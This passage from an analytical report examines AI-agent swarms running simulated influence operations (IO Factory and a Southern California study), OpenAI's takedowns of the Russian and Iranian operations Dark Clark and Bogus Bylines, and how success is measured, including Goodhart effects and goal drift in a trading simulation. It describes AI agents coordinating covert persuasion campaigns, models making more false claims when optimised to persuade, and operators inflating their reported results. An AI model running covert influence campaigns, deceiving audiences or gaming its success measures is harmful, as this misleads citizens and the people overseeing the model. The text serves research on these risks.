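| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
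| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Average size of the cascade from an operator's post | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 | – |

Density is the proportion of possible links that exist, and reciprocity is the proportion of existing links that run both ways. The similarity score compares the meaning of posts as well as their wording. A cascade is a post plus all the shares and replies that follow from it.

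Orlando and colleagues draw most attention to the middle column, where agents that knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as agents that met regularly, and scored slightly higher on density and reciprocity. They infer that large-scale coordination may not need a command structure. Luceri told Ballon that this "is not a future threat: It's already technically possible."

The appendix weakens the inference somewhat. In the known-teammates condition, the operators received a list of their teammates and an order to coordinate with them, and their instructions described coordination as essential to the campaign. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to work with them.

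The goal-only column is perhaps more striking. These operators had no list and no such order, yet 83% of their re-shares went to one another, even though each operator's nine colleagues made up only 18% of the other agents. The explanation may be simple: ten copies of one model with the same aim will tend to choose the same posts, and the posts that best served the aim came from the other copies. Ten admirers of a real candidate would do something similar without conspiring, but for an operator the practical result is much the same as if the accounts had conspired.

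The ordinary users shared the operators' posts more often as the conditions became more structured, from 0.75 times per post in the goal-only condition to 1.02 with known teammates and 1.19 with strategy meetings. They did not comment more, and the audience did not become more varied. The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42% to 47% and then 54% across the same conditions. However, an earlier preprint of the paper (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) reported only three runs per condition, and its hashtag table is identical to the later ten-run table, including the standard deviations. The figures for shares per post are also unchanged, while most other results changed slightly. Some of the audience results therefore appear to still rest on three runs.

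The team also tried a larger population of 500 agents, 100 of them operators, over 300 steps. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting at each step, which made the networks much sparser, but the goal-only condition again produced the least coordination. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, often failed to write campaign posts that suited the context. This is a minor obstacle to a real operation, since better open-weight models keep appearing.

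The researchers chose the candidate, the hashtag and the test of success. The agents decided only how to pursue the goal they were given. When the agents saw engagement figures in strategy meetings, they repeatedly recommended boosting whatever had already done well.

### IO Factory

*IO Factory* covers more of the cycle and runs at a much larger scale. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, built it with colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the *Science* article on malicious swarms. It has three layers. The control layer starts each run, advances the clock, checks proposed actions and moves the campaign from one phase to the next. The simulation layer contains the social platform and everyone on it. The evaluation layer records which simulated users saw which posts and calculates any change in their attitudes. Because the layers are separate, a researcher can change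 how the feed works without changing how results are measured, and can trace a shift in attitude back to the posts behind it.

In the main runs, the audience was 10,000 simulated users, and another 1,000 agents worked as operators through public accounts. The manager read summaries of the campaign and sent the operators private guidance, but never posted. The users, operators and manager all ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

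A campaign passes through ten phases. During reconnaissance, the operators study the population. During narrative design, the model writes candidate narratives, each with a core message, emotional hooks and an estimate of how well it might work. The operators then establish their accounts, publish the first material, relay it through other accounts, carry it into wider conversations and amplify it. During absorption, they step back while the material circulates. During adaptation, the manager reviews the results and can revise its guidance, send the campaign back to an earlier phase or let it finish. The last phase only produces the final records.

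The researchers ran two kinds of campaign. One aimed to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other aimed to lower trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same users, platform and measurements but no operators or manager. They calculated the campaign's effect by subtracting the average change in attitude in the paired run from the average change in the active run.

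On a scale from 0 to 10, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 and trust in Russia by 0.130, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three shifts are statistically significant, so the simulator produces them reliably. This significance is not evidence about a human population, because the 13 pairs sample only the simulator's randomness. The averages may also hide larger shifts. For the campaign against public institutions, the measure of how widely attitudes were spread was 4.71 with the campaign and 3.87 without it.

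An extra run with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators showed that the software can handle that size.

The researchers decided which attitudes to influence, in which direction and how to measure them, while the system wrote the narratives and chose the actions. Olejnik acknowledges this division in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*. By "autonomous" he means that no person directed each action once the campaign had begun. Whether the operation was the first depends on the definition, since CounterCloud had already automated the reading, writing and publishing. IO Factory added an audience and a feedback loop.

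The summaries the manager received also showed how the users' attitudes had changed, which no real operator can see directly. The pact system would have to guess at these changes from replies, shares and the occasional poll. IO Factory therefore automates the evaluation step, but under conditions that remove most of its difficulty.

The runs also do not show how much the manager contributed. The quiet runs had neither operators nor a manager, and no run used operators alone or replaced them with a thousand scripted bots. The closest evidence comes from Southern California, where the strategy meetings combined planning with evaluation. When operators held these meetings, rather than only knowing who their teammates were, their posts became more alike and they re-shared more of the same content, but the other measures in the table changed little.

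### How much of the audience's reaction the designers wrote

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, because defenders cannot look inside an attacker's system. This is a good reason to study the operators in a simulation. A simulated operator, like a real one, would be a language model that writes posts and reacts to a feed. Simulated citizens only stand in for people, so findings about a campaign's effect depend on how closely their responses match those of real people.

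In IO Factory, the designers wrote the rule that changes a user's attitude. When a user comes across a post, a language model acting as judge rates how relevant and persuasive it is, which way it points, and how confident the judge is in the reading. If the post qualifies, the software calculates:

change in attitude = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's readiness to update × a weight for repetition × the update rate for that attitude × direction × the judge's confidence

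The result is added directly to the user's score, which stays between 0 and 10. The repetition weight shrinks each time the user sees the same post again, until it reaches a minimum that the designers set.

The designers chose the update rate, which sets how far each exposure moves a user. If they doubled it, the reported shifts would roughly double, even with an identical campaign. The figure of 0.336 therefore cannot serve as an estimate of anything outside the simulator.

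Under this rule, the post, not the reader, determines which way the reader's opinion can move. As long as trust scores are zero or higher, an irritating post in favour of eating insects can move her towards eating them or leave her view unchanged, but it cannot put her off. The rule therefore omits the backlash that real campaigns sometimes provoke in the people they are trying to win over, and it also omits forgetting. Operators might still post off the point or fail to reach anyone, and ordinary users can write posts that push the other way, so the outcome is not wholly fixed in advance. But once enough relevant posts get through, the rule makes movement in the intended direction very likely.

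It is also odd that support for eating insects and trust in Russia rose by almost exactly the same amount. A real public would surely not respond so similarly to questions about diet and a foreign power, but the simulator applies the same formula to both scores.

Another problem is that Gemma apparently both wrote the operators' posts and judged their persuasiveness, and a model may well rate its own style as persuasive. Olejnik and his co-authors accept that the judge's ratings are not ground truth and recommend checking them against human ratings. They state repeatedly that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Olejnik's own article concludes more boldly that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". The two statements are compatible because a system can operate a whole campaign without persuading anyone.

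The Southern California simulation used no formula for its audience's attitudes. Each ordinary user had a profile and a political leaning, and Llama generated what such a person might write. The 2025 preprint also describes a random draw, with a threshold of one half, that governed which actions the agents took. It reports that more than 80% of the users on the campaign's side adopted the hashtag after seeing only ten of the operators' posts. That result is plausible for a model playing a partisan who has little else to talk about, but real partisans have other interests, and most of them ignore most hashtags. The researchers point out that even in the simulation, adopting the hashtag did not mean agreeing with the campaign.

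*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that language models in crowds, like people, form ties with those similar to themselves and influence one another, but that their toxic posting follows different patterns from people's. An argument about a defence pact could easily turn toxic, so a simulation of it might be inaccurate where the real argument would be most heated.

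Reach is easier to compare with reality than persuasion is. In IO Factory, about half of the simulated users had a recorded interaction involving an operator. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note, only 1% of users saw 70% of the material. Operators made up about one in eleven accounts in IO Factory and one in five in the Southern California simulation. Orlando and colleagues concede that this is a higher share than in real operations, and that no moderator removed any accounts. They advise readers to compare the conditions with one another and not to treat the numbers as forecasts.

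A stricter test would give a simulator the follower network and posts of a documented campaign and check whether it reproduces the campaign's actual reach. Orlando and colleagues plan to ground later work in data from verified operations, and the IO Factory team calls for calibration against real observations. Neither team has reported such a result yet.

### Which swarm capabilities have been shown

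In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues listed five advances that they think matter for influence operations. They hedged much of the list with "could" and "may", and the two simulations help distinguish what agents have done from what researchers expect them to do.

**Coordination without constant central command** has the best support. The article describes one adversary running thousands of personas that adapt locally and occasionally synchronise with a central node. IO Factory did this with a thousand operators, and the Southern California operators coordinated without any centre in two of the three conditions. How such behaviour changes as groups grow is less clear. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) shows that interaction can magnify individual models' biases or overturn their preferences, and that the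 effect does not grow in proportion to the number of agents. A campaign tested with fifty agents could therefore behave differently with five thousand. Other work has found agreement among as many as 1,000 agents, but they were making very simple choices. De Marzo, one of the researchers, told ScienceAlert in *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that this does not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. The suggestion that swarms might develop into loosely governed "societies" with their own norms is a projection.

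**Mapping and entering communities** has been only partly demonstrated. The IO Factory operators began by analysing the population, but the simulator held a complete record of who followed whom, what each user believed and how susceptible each was. On a real platform, an operator would see only a fraction of the network and could not see what users believed.

**Human-like behaviour** involves both convincing posts and variety between accounts. Language models write convincing posts, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research in which readers rated a model's falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. They also expect varied writing and posting rhythms to defeat detectors that look for suspicious similarity. But in the Southern California results, the operators' posts scored between 0.86 and 0.91 for similarity, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for ordinary users' posts, and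 the operators with the most structured coordination were the most alike. This suggests that agents do not vary their posts automatically, though nobody had asked these agents to hide, so they may still be able to.

**Self-optimisation** means using feedback to improve the campaign as it runs. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say that swarms may run millions of small experiments and spread the winning versions at machine speed. In both simulations the agents could act on feedback during a run, but the data were clean, and neither paper describes the agents testing rival versions of a message. A real platform would limit how quickly accounts could post, and human reactions would take hours or days. If most posts drew only two or three replies, the differences between versions would mostly be due to chance.

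**Permanent presence** is easy for software, which can run continuously. The larger claim is that swarms could settle in a community for a long time and gradually change its language, symbols and identity. The longest Southern California simulation lasted 300 steps, and its users could not get bored, fall out with each other or move to another platform. Members of a real community might well do those things before a swarm had changed them.

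## What counts as success in an influence operation

Real operators, unlike the manager in IO Factory, never see their audience's attitudes as numbers. They want to change what people think, and perhaps later what a parliament does, but they either cannot observe these changes or cannot tell what caused them. What they count as success therefore depends partly on what they can observe.

### From posts to political results

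| Level | What it might mean in the pact campaign | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The accounts publish 5,000 posts | Count the posts |
| Reach | 200,000 people have one on their screens | Platform figures, which may include the operation's own accounts |
| Engagement | Users reply or share 3,000 times | Count the reactions and remove those from the operation's own accounts |
| Changed belief | Fewer citizens expect the allies to defend them | Repeated surveys, with a comparison group |
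| Changed behaviour | More citizens vote for a party that opposes the pact | Votes, petitions, donations or attendance |
| Political result | Parliament refuses to renew membership | The vote is public, but its causes are not |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and an operation can also skip a level. For example, a minister may abandon the pact because he wrongly thinks voters have turned against it. The campaign then achieves its political result without changing public opinion.

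The gap is often widest near the top of the table. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives figures for Newstop Africa, a brand of the Russian-origin operation Stop News. Its YouTube channel, which used an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. On TikTok, 56 videos received 5,855 likes and between 87 and 63,300 views each. Yet the brand's main X account had 172 followers, none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. An operator could truthfully report the YouTube views to a sponsor and leave out the other findings.

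American military doctrine distinguishes measures of performance, which record whether a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the situation then changed as the commander wanted. For a leaflet drop, the number of leaflets that land on the right town measures performance, and the number of enemy soldiers who surrender measures effectiveness. Nimmo (2020), who then led investigations at the social media analysis company Graphika, points out in *The Breakout Scale* that the US Army's manual on information operations spends nine pages on assessing impact and stresses measurable changes in behaviour. He adds that the Internet Research Agency tracked likes and also counted its staff's daily posts and comments.

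The number of daily posts is a measure of performance. Likes are harder to classify, because they are actions by the audience and a manager can easily present them as an effect. But governments pay for covert campaigns to bring about some other change, so likes are evidence of effectiveness only if they correlate with that change.

Rushing and colleagues put the test further down the table. Their framework describes each side in a cognitive contest by its objectives, capabilities and costs. The objectives include "decision degradation", their term for the slower, worse or less confident decisions that an attack aims to cause. They also include a time horizon, because an operator who wants to disrupt a decision this week needs different evidence from one who wants to wear down trust over several years. Rushing and colleagues ask analysts to name the target population, the time window and the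 intended consequence for a decision. The official's order to weaken support for the pact doesn't specify any of these.

By this test, an operation can succeed without persuading anybody if it creates enough doubt to make the other side hesitate. But ministers delay decisions for many reasons, and a slower decision is sometimes better. The attacker also lacks the records needed to tell whether the operation caused a delay, since he would have to steal command logs like those in the Norland example.

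A campaign with a small effect can still count as a success if it costs almost nothing, because the sponsor can afford to run it again and the defenders may spend more on responding than the sponsor spent on attacking. Rushing and colleagues therefore ask whether each side can afford to keep producing or preventing effects. Cost matters more as AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but a cheap campaign that achieves nothing still fails on every other measure.

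### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for investigators who discover an operation while it is running. They seldom know what the operators want and usually can't measure a change in public feeling, but they can observe where a message travels. He starts from the "insertion point", the community where the operators plant their material. A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry the material into a new community.

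| Category | What places an operation there | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform and within the community where it started | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | It spreads between communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts and channels on three platforms, but only its own members reacted |
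| Three | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media outside the social platforms report or reproduce it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from an Iranian operation |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it | Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google and Hillary Clinton that the Russian outlet Sputnik had helped to spread |
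| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russian hackers' leak of Democratic Party emails led the party's chairwoman to resign |

An operation can move up the scale and fall back. Nimmo places the Internet Research Agency at the top in late 2016, but by October 2019 he could find its new campaign almost only on Instagram. Few operations stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract journalists, whose reports push the operation into Category Four.

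Category Six includes dangers as well as consequences. On 21 May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies at an Islamic centre in Houston, and one invitation encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and an estimated 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo says he first considered the operation a success but later doubted it. The Russians may have been delighted that anyone came or disappointed that nobody fought. He still puts the rallies in Category Six because investigators who had found them beforehand would have needed to act at once.

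The scale therefore ranks potential impact. Nimmo warns that a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate and find that everyone rejects it. Even hostile coverage can count as a breakout if it introduces the message to new people. A newspaper that debunks a forgery may move it into a higher category while making readers less likely to believe it.

Not every operation is meant to attract publicity. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that need to go viral but finds it limited for others. If the pact system held private conversations with the members of one parliamentary committee, it could change the vote while remaining in Category One.

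### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published by OpenAI on 8 October 2026, describes two operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. OpenAI traced Dark Clark to Russia and Bogus Bylines to Iran but did not identify the ultimate sponsor of either.

Dark Clark ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and its local staff apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region but also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

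Its operators forged "leaked" documents and audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed Ukrainian consul insulted the people of Ecuador. In another, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company announced that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied the claim, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, which relays reporting by NBC News.

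OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first time it had given that rating since it began publishing these reports. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI did so because of evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports that OpenAI also said the operation had contributed to public tension between Ukraine and Poland in one case.

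A politician's comment is good evidence that a forgery reached him, but not of what the public came to believe. In Bolivia, the official reaction was a denial. The operation arguably belongs in Category Six if a government statement counts as "some other form of concrete action", but its practical success was arguably lower if the denial worked. In the Polish case, Ukraine and Poland had already quarrelled over grain imports and wartime history for years, so a forged document might have added little to the dispute.

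The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists to offer real publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or syndicated across about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation also wrote social media comments in English and Persian, which usually drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from its own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports separate ratings of Category Four for the articles and Category Two for the comments, a difference that a single rating for the whole operation would have hidden.

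The Category Four rating depends on what counts as traditional media. Nimmo reserves the term for newspapers, magazines and broadcasters whose main business is not online, and he requires the material to appear in their main form of publication. OpenAI, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), said the Iranian operation's articles ran in small to medium online outlets, so some of them may not qualify on a strict reading. It still matters that editors accepted the articles, because readers then saw them under a publication's name and the outlets' own social accounts sometimes promoted them. But the scale gives the same category to an article on a little-read website and a report by Reuters.

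These ratings are high compared with OpenAI's earlier cases. None of the five operations it disclosed in May 2024 scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that a Russian operation from August 2026 reached the lower end of Category Three. Most of its posts got few views, but its Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers. A later edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* puts a cluster of accounts concerned with technology and tariffs in Category One. These cases are too few to establish that AI made the later operations more successful. OpenAI considered the methods of both October operations largely familiar from before generative AI, and Dark Clark's unwitting employees produced most of the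 centre's original work.

Both groups also used ChatGPT to write internal reports. Investigators usually lack an operation's own account of its aims and results, but OpenAI cautioned that the operators' claims did not necessarily reflect their real impact. According to UA.News' *OpenAI blocks accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence operations*, OpenAI found that both groups used questionable or deceptive methods to exaggerate their results. The Iranian group used what OpenAI called a "deceptive calculation" for its social media results. The Russian group asked the models to find incidents in the target countries that it could claim credit for, even if it had played no part in them.

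Operators have a motive to report success. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, and a firm that reports failure may lose its client. State employees want promotions and budgets. Their superiors can check claims about posts fairly easily, but if an alliance falls in the polls for a month, almost anyone who campaigned against it can claim to have caused the drop.

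### Why effects are hard to measure

Even an honest operator would struggle. Suppose half of the country supports the pact and the campaign lowers support by one percentage point. To detect the change, someone could compare two random groups of citizens, one exposed to the campaign and one not. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

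Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support the pact in each group, 0.50 and 0.49. Setting z₁ to 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group.

An ordinary opinion poll questions perhaps a thousand people. With two groups of that size, a researcher could reliably detect only changes of about six percentage points or more. Each halving of the change to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign can reduce that number, but some will drop out, and others may change their answers because the first interview made them think about the subject.

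The larger problem is that people who see the campaign may already differ from those who do not. Nobody assigns citizens at random in a real campaign, and the people who see hostile material about an alliance are often those who already follow accounts critical of it. If they oppose the alliance more than other people do, the campaign may have persuaded them, or it may have reached people who already opposed it. Comparing national polls from before and after the campaign does not solve this. In the months between two polls, a soldier may die on an allied exercise, fuel prices may rise or a foreign president may insult the prime minister. Any of these could move support by much more than one point.

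Counting reactions gives an incomplete measure of an operation's effect because, as Nimmo notes, an analysis of comments covers only the people who commented. He is also wary of the estimate that 126 million Americans could have seen the Internet Research Agency's Facebook posts between January 2015 and August 2017. The figure shows that the operation was large, but not how often each person saw the posts or what effect they had.

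Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) came closer to an answer for the same agency's work on Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 election with data on the posts that reached those users' feeds through the accounts they followed. This let them compare changes in each person's answers with how much of the agency's material had probably appeared on that person's screen.

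Exposure to the Russian accounts was concentrated among very few users and went largely to people who identified strongly as Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway. Users saw far more posts from ordinary news organisations and American politicians than from the Russian accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

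This study is the best individual-level evidence about that campaign, but its sample of 1,500 cannot rule out a very small effect, and the researchers did not assign who saw the posts. It covers only Twitter, not Facebook or the leaked Democratic emails, which reached the public largely through ordinary journalism. People also wrote these posts in 2016, before AI could answer each reader individually.

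### What persuasion experiments have found

Experiments can solve the comparison problem by assigning people to conversations at random. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans gave their views of the candidates and then talked to an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew they were talking to an AI.

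The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was roughly four times the effect earlier researchers measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. A person can move from 10 to 14 on such a scale and still vote as before, so the shift does not mean that 3.9% of Trump's voters changed sides.

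In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that the models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, and that they became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using either. Some of the models' claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

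In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues looked more closely at what makes a model persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group.

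Further training for persuasion increased the models' effect by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to participants' personal information made much less difference, which is surprising given how much public worry concerns personalised propaganda. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted average agreement by about 16 percentage points. In the part of the work that followed people for a month, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

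The team also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming clearly more persuasive, so the experiments do not show that lies persuade better than the truth. A likelier explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs short of true ones and starts supplying doubtful ones. If so, a system in the pact campaign could make false claims even if nobody had asked it to deceive, and one that kept to accurate claims might still persuade people.

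Both studies made their comparisons with people who had no persuasive conversation or with older results for advertising. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are important because they measure behaviour rather than stated opinions, and donating means giving up money, which moving a slider to please a researcher does not.

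### From an arranged conversation to a campaign

All these AI experiments study people who have agreed to take part and who stay to talk. An influence operation has to find people, get their attention and keep it while their friends, favourite newspapers and political parties tell them something else. Most people who see a political post scroll past it. Reaching people and holding their attention is the hardest part of a campaign's work, and the experiments estimate only what happens after that.

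Suppose a conversation lowers support for the pact by four percentage points among those who have it, and the system holds one with 1% of adults. If nobody else changes their mind, national support falls by 0.04 points. Detecting a change that small with the formula above would take about 24.5 million people in each group. If only 40% of the effect lasted until the vote, the fall would be 0.016 points.

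In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for reaching people as well as persuading them. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads once people were exposed to them. They then simulated the cost of that exposure and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But they judged conventional campaigning much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy millions of ad views more easily than it can get millions of people to talk to a chatbot.

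The experiments could also underestimate a campaign's effect. A persona that poses as a neighbour may earn trust that a declared AI does not, and it can come back to the subject for months. But it may lose all that trust at once if someone exposes it. In a very close vote, a small shift among the right people could change the result, though the operator would have trouble proving that he had caused it.

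A covert campaign can also surround one reader with accounts that all seem to agree. She may change her mind because of their arguments, or because she concludes that everyone else already agrees with them. Experiments that pair one person with one chatbot measure only the effect of the arguments.

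## How a system could set its own success criteria

The official's order to weaken support for the defence pact does not say whether a survey, a vote in parliament or a count of hostile replies will show that the campaign is working. If nobody in his ministry settles this, the system has to. The argument that it would then decide part of what success means runs as follows:

1. A broad objective does not fix a measure. Surveys, parliamentary votes and hostile replies could all count as signs of weaker support, and the order does not choose between them.
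2. A system that adapts needs a measure, because it has to tell better results from worse before it can improve anything.
3. The measure it adopts steers what it does next.
4. An operator who gives an adaptive system only a broad objective therefore also gives it part of the meaning of success.

This conclusion is modest, because the official still chooses the direction and delegates about as much as he would by sending the same order to a hired firm. The argument applies even to systems whose measure never appears as a number. If a language model infers from fifty replies that parents are getting worried and carries on as before, that inference is the measure. Scheduled botnets are an exception because they never adapt and so need no measure.

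### When replies and opinions favour different narratives

Suppose the pact system tries three narratives and shows each one to 100,000 people. All the numbers here are invented.

| Narrative | People who reply or share | People who stop supporting the pact | People who start supporting it | Net change in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied officers humiliate our soldiers | 4,000 | 300 | 500 | +200 |
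| The pact costs too much | 1,500 | 400 | 200 | −200 |
| The allies would not come if war broke out | 900 | 700 | 100 | −600 |

The humiliation story gets the most replies because people who already hate the pact enjoy repeating it and its supporters rush to argue. Some undecided readers find it insulting to the army and side with the allies. The story about broken promises worries people, and many of them say nothing.

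Two systems receive the same order. The one that counts replies and shares will use its next million views for the humiliation story. If the rates stay the same, 40,000 people will react and the pact will gain 2,000 supporters. The one that tracks opinion will choose the story about broken promises, and the pact will lose 6,000 supporters.

Opinion is the better measure here, but it is much harder to use. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, the system needs to show the humiliation story and the broken-promise story to about 390 people each to tell them apart by people's reactions. It needs about 61,000 interviews for each story to tell them apart by opinion in a country evenly split on the pact. Reactions are also free and often arrive within hours, so a programmer who wants the system to learn quickly will be tempted to use them as its measure of success.

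Replies and opinion may well be correlated in many real campaigns. The example shows only that one can change without the other, and what a system would do in that case.

### What happens when a system picks the winner

A measure can also be right on average and still mislead a system that uses it to choose among many options. Let U be a message's true effect on opinion and M the system's measurement of that effect:

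M = U + error

Suppose U and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and that across messages U has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3. M then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The system writes 1,000 messages and keeps the one with the highest M.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's M is about 6.48. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers optimise a language model against an imperfect score, gives the part of this that is real:

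expected U = average U + (M − average M) × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(error))

With these numbers, the expected U is 6.48 × 1/4, or about 1.6. If the system could select messages by U directly, it would get about 3.2, twice as much. Picking the best of just a dozen messages by their true effect would give about 1.6 as well.

| Messages tried | Winner's measured score | Winner's true effect | Best true effect available |
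|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.73 | 2.43 | 4.86 |

Trying more messages always helps in this model. But the winning message's score is four times its true effect however many messages are tried, so an operator who reads only the scores will greatly overestimate how well the campaign is working. The millions of small experiments that Schroeder and colleagues expect from swarms would not correct this.

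The result depends on the assumptions that each message has a fixed effect, that the error is independent of that effect and of the errors on other messages, that the system chooses once, and that nobody behaves differently because of the measurement. It also depends on extreme errors being as rare as they are under a bell curve. This is doubtful for social media, where a post can get a hundred times the usual number of shares because a celebrity mocked it.

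People often summarise the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is very weak when the error in the measure is normally distributed, because the link between measure and goal fades only slowly as the measure rises. When the error follows a power law, which makes enormous values much more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, so that pushing it higher selects worse options. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and find that the nature of the effect does not change when extreme values of both are rare. They also give an example where extreme errors are frequent and over-optimisation occurs.

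*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The selection model covers only the "regressional" one, in which the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the "extremal" case, optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation held. For example, mild doubts about the allies might reduce support for the pact, while wild accusations might make people laugh instead. In the "causal" case, the system changes the measure without affecting the goal. Hostile comments usually come from opponents of the pact, but if the system's own accounts post more of them, the number of opponents in the country stays the same. In the "adversarial" case, someone else, such as a contractor whose fee depends on the measure, games it.

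At least one of these other mechanisms probably matters in practice. If simple noise were the only problem, the true score would keep rising along with the measured one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that it did not, so either the noise violated the assumptions or another mechanism was at work.

### Turning a vague order into a measure

The simplest way for a system to acquire its own success criterion is to interpret its orders. Some of the best evidence on how models fill gaps in their instructions comes from a stock-trading simulation in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). An agent manages a portfolio with orders either to maximise profits or to minimise the companies' carbon emissions, and the available shares make it impossible to do both. News stories and emails push the agent towards the other goal but never order it to switch. The researchers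 call any movement away from the assigned goal "goal drift".

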